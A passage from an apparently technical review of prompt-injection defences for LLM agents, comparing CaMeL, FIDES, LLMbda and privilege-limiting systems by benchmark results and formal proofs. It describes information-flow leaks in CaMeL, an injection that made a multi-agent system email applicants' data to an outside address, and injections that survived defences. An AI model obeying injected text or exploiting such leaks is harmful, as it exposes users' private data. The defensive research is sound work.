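They ran one fixed type of attack against agents built on GPT-4o. The completion rates below are simple averages over AgentDojo's four groups of tasks.

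| | Successful injections | Tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES without policy checks | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 50% |

The policy checks stopped the attacks, and hiding data in variables let the agent complete some tasks that the checks would otherwise have blocked. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's advantage over an ordinary agent with the same checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

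The zeros depend on what counts as an attack. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successful attacks against FIDES with policy checks, but the researchers discarded them after reading the cases. Across all the agents, the discarded cases included calls that the policy had blocked, actions that it permitted, and attacks that changed only the text of an answer. Excluding the last two kinds is fair when testing whether the policy works, but they are the harms that this kind of design doesn't prevent.

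Costa and colleagues also took their labels from the benchmark, marking a data field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo injection used it. A company that labelled its own data this way would trust every channel it had not yet seen attacked, so it would still depend on knowing the attacks in advance. Labelling data by who can write to it would be safer.

CaMeL also reduces task completion. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran it on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark in which one agent delegates industrial maintenance tasks to others. CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Most failures occurred because the program had no step for something that emerged only after a tool returned data.

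Those tests ran without security policies enabled, so they measure only the performance lost by fixing the plan in advance. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that enabling CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of AgentDojo banking tasks it completed.

### Which designs have a proof

The argument for CaMeL's fixed plan is sound if its premises hold, but CaMeL's data tracking has no comparable proof. Garby and colleagues found two leaks in it. In a simplified version of one, a program sets the variable "rich" to true and changes it to false only if the user's bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips the change, so CaMeL never marks the variable as secret, even though its value reveals that the balance is high. An attacker can't write CaMeL's program, so this leak would occur only if the planning model produced such code by itself.

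The other leak occurs because CaMeL retries after a failure. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal the rest.

Costa and colleagues claim that FIDES formally guarantees explicit secrecy, which rules out copying secret data directly into a place the attacker can see. The guarantee does not cover what an attacker could infer from which tools the agent calls. They consider a stronger property too restrictive because it would essentially forbid any publicly visible action after the agent had read something secret.

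Garby and colleagues prove a stronger property for LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. If two inputs differ only in data that an observer isn't allowed to learn about, the observer sees the same distribution of results, except possibly for whether the program finishes. A version of the theorem also covers attackers who choose all the untrusted inputs. The proofs are machine-checked and apply to every program in the language, including agents that write and run code.

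An agent written in LLMbda completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL without its policy checks, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. The theorem is about information flow and doesn't guarantee that every attack fails, because a program may explicitly reclassify untrusted data as trusted, and an attacker's goal may lie within the permitted actions. The two successful attacks therefore don't contradict it.

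*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) compares an agent with an imaginary copy that has the same plan and permissions but never obeys untrusted text. The agent is secure in this sense if an attacker can't use an injection to learn anything the copy wouldn't also reveal. An assistant that sends the user's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting is therefore secure even if an injection triggers the reply, because an ordinary request would have revealed the calendar too.

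Dongol's main theorem is about a rule under which the agent, once it first reads untrusted data, permanently loses every tool that an injection could call. The rule secures every plan, provided that each injection causes a single tool call, when the model obeys doesn't depend on secrets or on which calls the system blocks, and the attacker can't time the agent's messages. This proof is also computer-checked.

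The rule would stop the agent from finishing the article task, because the agent would lose its messaging tool before it could write to Alice. The theorem also covers only leaks, so it does not apply to an injection that makes an agent delete a file.

Dongol also shows why a user's approval should cover the exact message. If the user approves only the next use of the email tool, an injected call can use that approval to send private data before the agent sends the real reply.

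### Agents that call other agents

A guarantee for one agent may not hold when several work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A coordinating agent got information about job applicants from a database agent, used a quarantined model to summarise it, and instructed a notification agent to send the summary to a colleague. An injection in the database ended up in the summary, which the coordinating agent pasted into its instruction. The notification agent's planning model treated the whole instruction as trusted and emailed the applicants' data to an outside address.

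Although each agent followed a plan based on what it treated as trusted, the system as a whole did not. The researchers propose passing instructions and data between agents separately and having the interpreter reject any instruction that contains tool output.

They tested this on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo with 949 attacked cases for each of five models. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and zero with the remedy. The attacks were not adapted to the defence, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without protection, so the zero success rate is weaker evidence than the argument from the design. One of the researchers had helped develop CaMeL.

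### Limits on privileges without the same proof

Many defences restrict what an agent may do without proving that untrusted text can't influence its decisions. The simplest, a tool filter, has the model list the tools the task requires at the start and removes the rest. In Costa and colleagues' tests, this reduced successful injections from 152 to 20. On the article task, it would remove the file and payment tools, but an injection could still get the agent to message the wrong person.

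Damianakis and Psounis tested three more elaborate systems: Progent, which controls the agent's privileges; DRIFT, which isolates injected text and applies rules that can change during a task; and ROPE, which enforces policies based on where data came from. All three had kept the success rate of AutoDojo's adaptive attack below 10% on AgentDojo.

The researchers replayed one successful injection from each scenario that AutoPI had broken on undefended Qwen3.6-35B. They ran each injection once, unchanged, with each defence in place. All three defences supported 351 of these scenarios.

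| Defence | Injections that succeeded again | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Progent | 7.7% | 27 |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 9 |
| ROPE | 8.3% | 29 |

The defences stopped more than 90% of the injections, but they also lowered task completion without attacks by between 18 and 32 points. AutoPI had developed these injections against an agent with no defence and did not adapt them. Its success rates against the defences are therefore lower bounds on what it could achieve in these scenarios if it searched against each defence, and they can't establish how robust the defences are. Adaptive attacks have often overturned results from static ones, so the true rates could be much higher.

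Damianakis and Psounis don't explain how the surviving injections worked. Some may have reached their goal through permitted actions, which could also happen with CaMeL. Others may have exploited a rule that was too loose. A developer would need to know which kind of injection occurred, because a stricter rule could stop the second kind but might block legitimate work if used against the first.

### What is left for training

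A trained defender such as ReTA also tries to keep the agent's actions in line with the user's request, but it relies on a model to judge each tool call beforehand. This is more flexible than a fixed plan when the next step depends on what the agent has just read. But an unfamiliar attack can change the model's judgement, while it can't add a step to CaMeL's program. He et al. left designs like CaMeL out of their comparison because a reliable test would need tasks in which both security and usefulness depend on untrusted data.

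The two approaches can work together, because they reduce different parts of the risk. Let $q$ be the probability that a hostile text misleads the model, and $H_{\max}$ the worst harm that the agent's permitted actions could then cause. The expected harm from the attack is at most

$$q\,H_{\max}.$$

Training lowers $q$ for the attack families it covers, and perhaps for similar ones. For an entirely new family, a cautious developer should assume that $q$ could be 1, so that only $H_{\max}$ limits the expected loss. Suppose a policy lets an agent make one payment per task, of at most $200, to a supplier the user has already approved. A new attack that always works can misdirect at most $200 per task. If training reduces its success rate to 1%, the expected loss is at most $2 per task.

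Training coverage therefore still matters wherever a model interprets untrusted text and the system acts on the result. With CaMeL, that includes the content of summaries, the answers that select a branch, and values the quarantined model extracts, such as dates and amounts. The agent training loops described earlier mostly reward an attacker for making the agent take a wrong action. A developer who uses CaMeL would also need to reward the attacker for causing false summaries and wrong answers, then test the quarantined model on attack families withheld from training.

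CaMeL's planning model needs training too, because it reads text the user pastes as part of the trusted request. It could therefore write an attacker's instruction into the program before the interpreter has anything to isolate. A policy might still block the resulting tool call, but otherwise the agent depends on the model recognising the attack. Anthropic found that early snapshots of Claude Opus 5.5 were vulnerable to attacks in pasted text.
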